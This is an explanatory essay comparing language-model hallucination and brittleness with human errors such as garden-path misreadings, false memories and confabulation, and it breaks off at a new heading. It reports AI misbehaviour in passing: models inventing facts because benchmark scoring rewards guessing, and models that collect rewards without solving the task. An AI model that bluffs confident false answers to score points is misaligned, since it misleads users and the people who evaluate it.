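# Whether Language Model Hallucination and Brittleness Differ in Kind from Human Cognitive Errors

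## What it would mean for two errors to be of the same kind

Large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, make some mistakes that resemble human ones. A model may give a detailed account of an event that never took place, as a witness in court may, or solve a problem in one wording and fail on it in another, as schoolchildren do. Psychologists have catalogued human errors of this sort for decades, and researchers now give models the same or closely related problems. Some observers take the models' mistakes as a sign that models do nothing like human reasoning. Others reply that people also do surprisingly badly when tested under the same conditions.

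Whether the mistakes differ in kind depends on what a model does when it produces an answer and on what "kind" means.

### How a language model produces text

A language model computes probabilities. Given the opening of a text, it assigns to every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (in practice the units are often pieces of words, which engineers call tokens). The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

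P(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A program writes by picking a word from the distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training. In the usual procedure, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), the network starts with no rules of grammar, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights so that each actual next word in a large body of text becomes more probable. Almost all current models are transformers, which can access every earlier word of their input directly. Recurrent networks, an older design, take in one word at a time and carry a fixed-size internal state forward.

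Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a person or a checking program judges to be right. They also let it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that these steps help because a transformer that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. Theorists have proved that a single pass through the network cannot solve many step-by-step problems. Each extra word adds another pass and records a partial result that later passes can use. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out steps in this way, and users can often set how much the models write.

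A finished product contains more than the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the word "harness" for the ordinary code around a model, which builds its prompts, calls outside tools such as a web search, and tracks the state of a task. An experiment on a bare model from 2022 and one on a product from 2026 may therefore test quite different systems, even if both are described as tests of "the model".

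A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. Some writers prefer the term confabulation, which psychologists use for a false memory or explanation that a person gives sincerely. Next-word training does not reward truth as such, so a model produces true statements over false ones only where the true ones are more probable or where later training favours them. Brittleness is a large change in performance after a change to the input that should not matter, such as new names in an arithmetic problem. Calling a model brittle therefore requires a judgment about which changes are irrelevant to the ability in question.

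### Four tests

The claim that human and machine errors differ in kind is trivially true if it means only that one sort involves neurons and the other involves arithmetic on chips, and trivially false if any two wrong answers count as the same kind of error. Four tests help identify the interesting versions of the claim that lie between these two readings.

- Inputs: do the two errors arise on the same questions?
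- Cause: does a like process produce them, at a level of description that a brain and a network could share, such as running out of room for intermediate results?
- Sign of doubt: does something inside the system mark the error as it happens? In a person this might be a feeling of unsureness, in a model a probability spread over several answers.
- Remedy: does the same treatment reduce both, be it more time, a worked example, or pen and paper?

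Two errors can be of the same kind by one of these tests but not by another. Suppose a tired proofreader and a simple spell-checker are given the same text, and both miss "form" where the writer meant "from". The proofreader saw the expected word instead of the printed one, while the spell-checker accepted "form" because it was in its dictionary. The proofreader may catch the mistake after a night's sleep, but the spell-checker will miss it every time.

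*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports how people and 31 models answered questions about the meaning of the same difficult sentences. Some were garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong reading that a later word overturns. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. Others were doubly nested, with a clause inside a clause inside a clause, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People answered 25.8% of the garden-path questions and 32.3% of the doubly nested ones correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set low, scored 46.8% and 98%. At that setting, people and GPT-5 seem to share at least some of the garden-path errors but not the nesting errors.

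Amouyal and colleagues offer a conjecture about the reason. Nested sentences strain working memory, which holds material while a mind is using it, and models have far more of it than people. Garden-path sentences require discarding an interpretation already formed. If this is right, a model could share the human difficulty with the deer sentence but not the one with the teacher sentence, because the two human errors have different causes.

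The experiment tested a possible remedy, more reasoning, only on the models. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort improved its scores on the four types of garden-path sentence by 29 to 55 percentage points, but written-out reasoning lowered the scores of several smaller models. It is unknown whether a second look would help people as much, because they saw each word alone for 400 milliseconds and could not go back. Answers that took them longer than five seconds counted as wrong. The answer key also requires "no" for whether the man hunted the deer, though the sentence leaves that open, so some of the "errors" by both people and models may be sensible guesses.

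### Competence and performance

A low score under such conditions may reflect the conditions more than the reader. Linguists and psychologists commonly describe this using a distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to Noam Chomsky in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when something prompts it to express that knowledge. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "know", since applying it to a machine might beg the question. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who passes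 an examination by cheating, or perform badly despite having it, like a student who fails because of anxiety.

Firestone illustrates the point with infants. Babies may let go of their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they expect unsupported objects to fall. Psychologists therefore tested for this expectation in a way that did not depend on hand control. In puppet shows, an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. Infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which showed that they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

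Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much harder to blame the vocal tract.

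Psychologists call a comparison that makes such allowances "species-fair." Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people with machines, based mainly on research on image recognition.

1. Limit machines like humans. Game-playing programs often adopt strategies that experts find nonsensical, but many of them see the whole map at once and react faster than any hand could. Equalising this might make their play look more human. (Altered images that fool machine vision are another case in which limits on human eyesight may account for part of a difference.)

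2. Limit humans like machines. An image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "a meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, the people agreed with the machine's odd-looking labels more often than chance would predict.

3. Fit the task to the species, even if that means using different materials. Experimenters who study reward give rats water and children stickers, because paying both in dollars would test nothing of interest. In one study of vision, people recognised objects from small patches of a photograph until the patch shrank past a critical size, and then abruptly failed, while networks declined gradually. The patches, however, were ones that researchers had selected for human viewers. With patches selected for the networks, the networks showed the abrupt drop as well.

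Some differences between human and machine performance don't seem to come from constraints on eyesight, labels or materials. In work that Firestone reviews, nine image networks from the late 2010s performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

The human side of a comparison needs as much care as the model side, but often gets less. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found published comparisons that omit how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much individuals varied. One claim that a classifier had beaten human performance rested on a single human annotator. An average without a measure of spread is not much better, since a model that beats the average may have beaten every participant or only the inattentive ones. Cowley and colleagues ask researchers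 to consider in advance what each side brings to the task (for example, people tire and forget, but they also know what street signs mean), to match the trials, and to follow the ordinary practices of experimental psychology, including pilot studies.

### Biases in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models in one direction only. Critics ask whether a model that succeeds has the ability or has found some trick, but few ask whether a model that fails has the ability and something else got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for taking every failure as proof that the ability is missing and ignoring auxiliary factors, which are other causes of failure.

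They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in models. The first is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank compared two tests of a model's sensitivity to grammar. One asks the model which of two sentences is better English. The other checks directly whether it assigns "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". The direct check often gave better results, so the question had also been testing the ability to judge sentences. The second factor is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers. Its answer to the same question changed from wrong to right as the repetitions increased, with no change to the weights. The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Small networks learning modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had already formed a general method while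 still getting new sums wrong, because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it.

Blaming errors on extra demands could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that an extra demand actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. People disagree about when the second condition is met. In the dispute over letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, for example, they disagree about whether counting letters is part of the ability or an extra demand. An explanation that blames an extra demand should also be tested by experiment. The claim about infants and gravity became credible only after researchers used a test that didn't depend on infants' clumsy hands, and the infants showed the expectation.

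The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot amount to real competence. Their example is addition. A system that looks up every sum in a table is not competent, because it fails on any sum outside the table. But a network might learn a general procedure for adding that no human uses, and it is hard to say what it would lack. They accept people as the place to begin looking for competence, but they do not accept that a system must resemble people to have it, so they can grant that human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking in language, and that models learn from human text, without making people the only yardstick.

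If the test of cause shows that a person and a model err through different processes, their errors differ in an important respect, but this does not imply that either lacks the ability.

Buckner (2021) makes a related charge in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, using the word "anthropofabulation", which he coined, for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Critics of deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, complain that it needs too much data, that it is brittle, that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, and that it finds ways to collect a reward without solving the problem. Buckner replies that people's decisions are also opaque and that people are notorious for gaming rewards. This reply works better for some of the complaints than for others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol,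 played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers that human learning draws on more examples than common sense supposes. That may well narrow the gap of two thousand to one, but it may not close it. The article doesn't examine language, though it remarks that the same biases appear there.

The opposite mistake is to read human traits into a machine because its text sounds human. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, notes that this habit has become widespread now that readers often cannot tell a model's prose from a person's. The mistake bears on the test of doubt because when a model produces the words "I'm not sure, but I think", those words are themselves probable text. Only measurement can show whether they correspond to any uncertainty in the model's own probabilities. Millière and Rathkopf grant that reading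 too much into models is perhaps the more irresponsible of the two errors, but they deny that the solution is to read too little into them.

### Nested sentences: a gap that closed

One dispute illustrates most of these considerations. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", and the pair nested between them, "man" and "holds", must also agree. Many linguists regard the ability to process such nesting as a hallmark of human language, so it is an obvious thing to test in a machine.

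Lakretz and colleagues first studied recurrent networks. They switched off units one at a time and found that a handful of the 1,300 carried the information "singular" or "plural" from a subject to a distant verb. When one clause was nested inside another, these units held the number of the outer subject, and the network had no reliable place to store the number of the inner one. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb whenever other words separated it from its subject. The network did fail, scoring below the 50% expected by chance with two verb forms, because it carried over the number of the outer subject and so chose the wrong form more often than the right one.

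They then tested 61 students in Milan, native speakers of Italian, who had to spot agreement errors in sentences that appeared one word at a time. The students, too, made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. But on the hardest sentences, the students still performed marginally above chance.

Transformers had overtaken recurrent networks by then, and in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether they did any better. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two model families from 2019, were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb. When three words, such as "near the cabinet", separated the two, the models fell below chance on some sentences whose nouns differed in number. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' handling of syntax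 is brittle compared with people's.

The students, however, had received much more help than the models. Each of their two sessions opened with instructions and 40 practice trials, and after every trial they learned whether they had been right. The models received only the beginning of a sentence. In a reply that Lappin recounts, as do Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen first gave a few example sentences to two versions of a larger model, Chinchilla. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as the students, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version did better than they did on almost every structure. Both versions improved with eight examples. Lampinen points out that two examples contain less information than the instructions the students had.

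This leaves no grounds for saying that models of that type cannot handle nesting. The examples probably revealed the ability instead of teaching it, because two sentences are very little from which to learn a principle of grammar, and the students' 40 practice trials are open to the same doubt. A weaker conclusion about the older models is safer, since Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt, and some of the improvement may come from Chinchilla's greater size. Even with the examples, the comparison was not fair in every respect, because the students had to find mistakes in Italian at half a second a word, while the English-language models of 2022 only had to assign one verb form a higher probability than another.

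Equal scores also don't show that two readers used the same method. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote pairs of nested sentences with the same grammar, one plausible and one absurd (a mailman seats a waiter). A reader who relied on grammar alone would do equally well on both. At one level of nesting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, answered 99.2% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 95.4% for absurd ones. At six levels, the figures were 80.9% and 43%. As the nesting deepened, its answers depended more on what usually happens in the world. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the figures at six levels rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, though in two other model families written reasoning helped more with the plausible sentences.

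Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this with people, in whom they found no consistent effect of plausibility. Their human evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with 24 volunteers, three per sentence. There is also good evidence that people rely on plausibility in other sentences. Most readers take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that no head injury should be ignored, but its literal meaning is the opposite. Amouyal and colleagues found that people interpreted only 28% of such sentences correctly, compared with 83% for GPT-5. People and models may well share the error of falling back on what is likely when the grammar becomes hard to follow.

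People fail on nested sentences, according to the standard explanation, because their working memory is limited. Their grammar permits any depth of nesting but their memory does not, so the difficulty grows with each level. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) restates this explanation and uses it to argue against the idea that a language model could serve as a theory of the human mind, since current models do not separate what the grammar allows from what memory can hold. Lappin likewise attributes the models' advantage to their nearly perfect access to everything in a long input, where people must filter and forget. The recurrent networks of 2020 did have a memory bottleneck. Lakretz and colleagues raised the possibility that the network differed from people only in degree, in that it could track one long-distance agreement and people could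 track two. If they were right, the older and weaker networks erred more like people on this one construction than the transformers that replaced them did.

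## False memories and invented facts

People lose track of a nested sentence because their working memory runs out. They also remember things that never happened, an error that looks much more like a model confidently giving the wrong birthday. Psychologists can produce false memories in healthy volunteers using only a list of words.

### Remembering a missing word

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, participants study lists of related words. One list begins "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" but omits "sleep", the word they all relate to. Participants then either write down every word they remember or say whether each word they are shown was on a list. Many report the missing word. The norms in *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory"* put false recall at 65% for "window", 61% for "sleep" and 60% for "doctor". These were among the most effective of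 36 lists, so the typical rate is lower.

*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on this error. Four or five related words are enough to produce it, and the false memory can last for weeks or months. Warning people about the missing word before they study the list makes the error less common but does not eliminate it. Participants are also very confident in the false memory. When experimenters ask whether they remember seeing the word or only know that it was on the list, they tend to say they remember it, as if they could recall details of the moment they saw it.

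Researchers disagree about the cause. On one account, reading "bed" and "tired" automatically activates "sleep" in a network of word associations, and people then have to work out whether they read the word or only thought of it. When this check, called monitoring, fails, they report the word. On another account, people store the exact words and the general meaning separately, and the meaning lasts longer. A third account holds that people compare each test word with everything in memory and add up the similarities. "Sleep" resembles every word on its list, so its total is high. Coane and colleagues conclude that no account explains all the findings. On all three, though, the error arises from the same processes that let people recognise the words they did see.

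de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the recognition test to six open models from 2024. Each model received 12 lists in one message and then answered 168 questions about whether a particular word had been on them. People wrongly accept about 70% of the missing words from these lists. The larger model in each of the three families accepted about 1% or none. Two of the smaller ones did show a weak form of the human error: Gemma2 9B rejected every unrelated new word but accepted about 20% of the missing ones, and Llama3.1 8B accepted about 7%. The third small model accepted around a third of all new words, related or not, which is just poor performance.

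Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran the task on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The model recognised every word it had studied and accepted 11.4% of the missing words, against 5.3% of other new words. Two small open models accepted none of the missing words. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect. That seems too strong, because the eight lists provided only eight missing words to test and 11% is far below 70%.

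A bigger problem with using this task on models is that the lists remain in the model's input throughout the test, so it can use them for every answer. A person holding the printed lists would do very well too. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "inherently flawed in the case of memory". The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can retrieve information from their input, but they show little about how reliably models reproduce what they learned in training, which is closer to a person's long-term memory.

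A model can misremember text that is still in its context if the load is heavy enough. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave 980 invented pairings of objects with locations to GPT-4.1, then tested it on those pairs and on 980 recombinations of the same names. Some names occurred in a single pair and others in as many as 20. The model accepted at least 97% of the real pairs at both extremes, but it accepted 16.9% of the recombinations when each name had occurred once and 52.5% when each had occurred 20 times. It was more likely to accept a false pair when the parts were more familiar, which fits the summed-similarity account of human false memory. This is better evidence of a shared error than the word lists are.

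The model's internal probabilities show some doubt. For recombinations of names that had occurred once, they strongly favoured "new" on average. For names that had occurred 20 times, "old" and "new" were about equally likely on average, but individual cases varied widely, so the model gave many false pairs a high probability of being "old", sometimes with as much confidence as people have when they falsely remember "sleep".

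Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a fairer comparison in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*. Their experiment would use ambiguous or misleading cues to test long-term memory in both people and models, instead of testing memory for a list just studied. They expect models to invent more when the prompt is vaguer, but the proposal contains no results.

### Confabulation and claims to impossible knowledge

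Some patients with brain damage act on false memories. Neurologists call this confabulation. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after a blood vessel in her brain burst. She believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought the court was expecting her. The false ideas mostly come from real experiences, usually habits.

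Schnider attributes the condition to the loss of a filter that normally signals when a memory has nothing to do with the present. When patients have damage in only one area, it is in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, or in a region directly connected to it.

A simple test identifies these patients. They watch a long series of pictures and say when one repeats. In the first round, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. In the second round, the same pictures appear again, so they all look familiar, and the patient has to sense whether each one has already appeared in that round. Healthy people rarely get this wrong, and amnesic patients who do not confabulate do not get worse from one round to the next. With each round, confabulating patients more often say they have already seen a picture in that round when they have not. When patients regain the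 ability to do the test, they stop confabulating.

Electrical recordings of healthy brains show a distinct response to these familiar-but-new pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while the response that marks recognition comes only after 400 to 600 milliseconds. If Schnider is right, the filter works before a person is aware of what the memory is. That would explain why the patients feel no doubt, since they could not notice that a signal was missing.

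Healthy people can also claim knowledge that they cannot have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people about financial concepts, some of which did not exist. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented concepts, independently of their actual expertise (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The effect was specific to the subject, with people who thought they were good at biology making more false claims about biology. People apparently judged whether they knew a term partly by how knowledgeable they thought they were about its subject.

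These human errors have at least three causes: strong associations, a missing signal about the present, and overestimating one's own expertise. Anyone comparing them with model errors needs to specify which cause they mean.

### How training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

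Their explanation begins with the base model, the network after next-word training and before any further training. They assume that the training text contains no false statements, though real text contains many, which makes the problem worse. They prove that a well-trained base model will still produce false statements, because producing only true ones is at least as hard as telling true from false.

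1. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to the errors.

2. Set up a sorting test, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Use the language model as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

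3. Consider the errors that pass as valid. Each has a probability above 1/|E|. So if 10% of all errors pass, the model must produce those errors at least 10% of the time.

4. Now consider the valid statements that fall below the threshold. Suppose they make up 10% of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, it too will produce statements from below the threshold about 10% of the time. Valid statements can account for very little of this, since there are few of them compared with the errors and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of that 10% therefore goes to errors as well.

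5. Add the two contributions. The sorting test averages over its two halves, so the error rate in writing is about twice the error rate in sorting:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small because, if it were large, rescaling some of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made such an easy improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and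 reinforcement learning made it less so.

The inequality matters only when correct answers are hard to tell from incorrect ones. Correct spellings are easy to recognize, and models rarely misspell words, but recognizing a correct birthday can be impossible because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If a person's birthday was not in its training data, a model can do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one.

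Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the notebook only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of birthdays that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how often the model will be asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen. If 20% occur once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

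The bound contains corrections that matter in small samples. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points when N is a million and by about 1.5 when N is 100 million. The bound is therefore weak for small collections of facts. It is nearly exact for large ones, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that does hardly any worse than the bound requires.

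The theory predicts a different pattern of errors from the one in the word-list task. People falsely remember "sleep" because so many words on the list are related to it, whereas a model gets a birthday wrong because its training data contained little evidence of the right date. Models seldom get a famous person's birthday wrong, such as Einstein's. The two errors therefore differ by the test of inputs. The model's error is closer to that of a person who is asked for a stranger's birthday and made to answer.

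Some invented answers have other causes and need other remedies. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably in part because the network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, one. Writing out steps helps a model count letters, but it cannot recover a birthday that the model never learned.

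Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's shorter account, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, takes the opposite view. Xu argues that a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 even if it has never seen that calculation. A system that declined to go beyond its records would be little more than a database, but one that does go beyond them will sometimes be wrong. Xu accepts that one type of hallucination, contradicting a fact in the training text, is correctable, and compares it with the Mandela effect, in which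 large numbers of people misremember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. No experiment supports this analogy. On the main point, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Abstaining can remove false statements, but it also removes good inferences, so somebody has to decide how many good inferences to give up to avoid false statements.

### Why models go on guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination, but the models still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field scores benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave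 no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model that is 10% sure of its answer would then score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average by guessing, so it does better by saying "I don't know". Without a penalty, the same guess would score 0.1 on average.

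| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Students respond to the same incentives by guessing on multiple-choice tests and bluffing in essays. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people nevertheless learn to admit ignorance because bluffing is punished outside school, whereas developers judge models mainly by exams.

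By simple arithmetic, guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules, but it is less clear how much of the problem the rules explain. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and the inventions became rarer, and developers train for other things besides high benchmark scores. Still, the explanation fits DeepSeek-V3's failure to follow the instruction to answer only if it knew. It also suggests that the same remedy could work for people and models, because a penalty for wrong answers that makes a student leave a question blank might also make a model abstain.

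Looking things up also helps both people and models. A person can check a diary, and a model with a search tool can find a birthday. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Signals of familiarity inside models

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes what it has learned from what it has not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity, in which many concepts overlap, into a much larger number of separate features that are easier to interpret. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, as one it could recall facts about.

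Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features. They could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it had learned about, or invent details about unknown people when it would otherwise have declined. So the features help cause these behaviors. They seem to work by disrupting the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name forward to the point where the answer begins.

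The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model built on it. This suggests that next-word training had already produced a distinction between known and unknown names, and that later training made refusals depend on it.

The experiment suggests how ordinary inventions might arise. A name may be common enough to set off the "known" signal even though the model has learned little about the person. The signal would then remove the obstacle to answering, and the model would produce whichever detail is most probable. Ferrando and colleagues caused such errors deliberately, so their results do not show how many everyday inventions begin this way. But the explanation is plausible, and it resembles what Atir and colleagues found in people, who took their familiarity with finance in general as evidence that they knew a particular term.

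More recently, *HalluSAE* (2026) linked internal features to specific types of mistake, including shifted numbers and confusion between entities. Using only 100 features, its method detected hallucinations better than an earlier approach that used more than 30 times as many variables. An outside program can use such features to detect errors, and in principle the model could too, but it does not necessarily do so.

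Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of its uncertainty. A model that has learned a date will usually repeat it, while DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word "confabulation" for arbitrary answers like these, which change from one attempt to the next. Repeated questioning detects only this kind of error, because a model may consistently repeat a falsehood that was common in its training text.

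Models often do better on the test of doubt than people do in the word-list task, where the false memory feels like a real one. The signals inside models are closer to the one that Schnider's patients have lost. Both kinds of signal hold something back, and false statements get through when they fail. But they carry different information. Schnider's filter separates memories that concern the present from those that do not, and the psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions did once have patients to see. The model's features indicate whether it has facts about a name.

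### Whether true and false statements come from one process

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI methods, thinks such comparisons are confused. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He argues that none of these causes applies to models, which produce every statement, true or false, by reconstructing which words are likely. He writes that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood" and never check their facts.

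Parts of Marcus's argument are right. Human falsehoods have more varied causes, and a model has no financial interest in lying. He also says that the process would produce some errors even with perfect data, and Kalai and colleagues proved this for calibrated base models.

Language models produce true and false statements by the same process, in the sense that they calculate probabilities the same way for every word, but this does not distinguish them from people. Coane and colleagues review theories in which people correctly recognise "bed" and incorrectly recognise "sleep" through the same associations, stored meaning or sum of similarities. On this view, remembering is always partly reconstruction, with general knowledge filling the gaps, so one would expect it to produce both true and false memories.

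Marcus could reply that people also monitor their memories by asking themselves where a memory came from, which is why warnings reduce false recall. Monitoring is a better place to draw the line, and the familiarity features matter here because a model that declines to answer when it does not recognize a name has some control over its output, even if the control is crude. Marcus is right that a model cannot determine what is true from familiarity alone, since a widespread myth is familiar too. But human monitoring does not directly test for truth either. It tests whether a memory came from the list or, in Schnider's task, whether it belongs to the current round.

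His statement that models never check their facts applies to a bare model that must answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1 can spell out a word before it counts the letters, and a product can search the web and compare its answer with what it finds, though these checks can fail, as people's checks can.

The evidence therefore does not support Marcus's argument for a difference in kind. There is a stronger case that the causes differ in other ways. The best-understood human false memories come from strong associations, while the best-understood cases of models inventing facts come from rare facts combined with a reward for answering.

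### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

A hallucination in a person is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. The word is misleading for a language model that invents a birthday, because the model has perceived nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for more precise metaphors in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) also prefer "confabulation", which means a plausible fabrication without any intention to deceive. They would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody said, especially when the recording is silent or unclear. They also don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats an error from its training text, because the model is then misinformed.

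Their comparison is based on behaviour. Leading questions, for example, affect both people and models. Witnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass, and a model is more likely to give a false answer if the user asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism. But de Boer and colleagues insist that the mechanisms are fundamentally different, because models have no episodic memory (memory of events they lived through) and no conscious self. Schnider's patients illustrate the difference, since they confuse their own past with the present and act on that confusion. "Confabulation" is a good description of a model's false output, as long as readers don't take it as a diagnosis.

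"Bullshit" is the most specific of the three terms. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it for speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. The term fits a model that guesses because guessing scores points. It is a worse fit for the chat models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, because those models decline some questions about unknown names, and indifference to truth would not produce refusals. A student who bluffs in an exam knows that the answer is a guess. The nearest equivalent in a model would be an internal signal that marks a name as unknown while the text supplies a birthday anyway, and researchers can look for that directly.

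## Made-up explanations of one's own choices

People often don't notice when the reasons they give for their choices had nothing to do with those choices. Language models also give reasons for their answers, and researchers can now compare some of those reasons with what happened inside the model.

### Reasons people give

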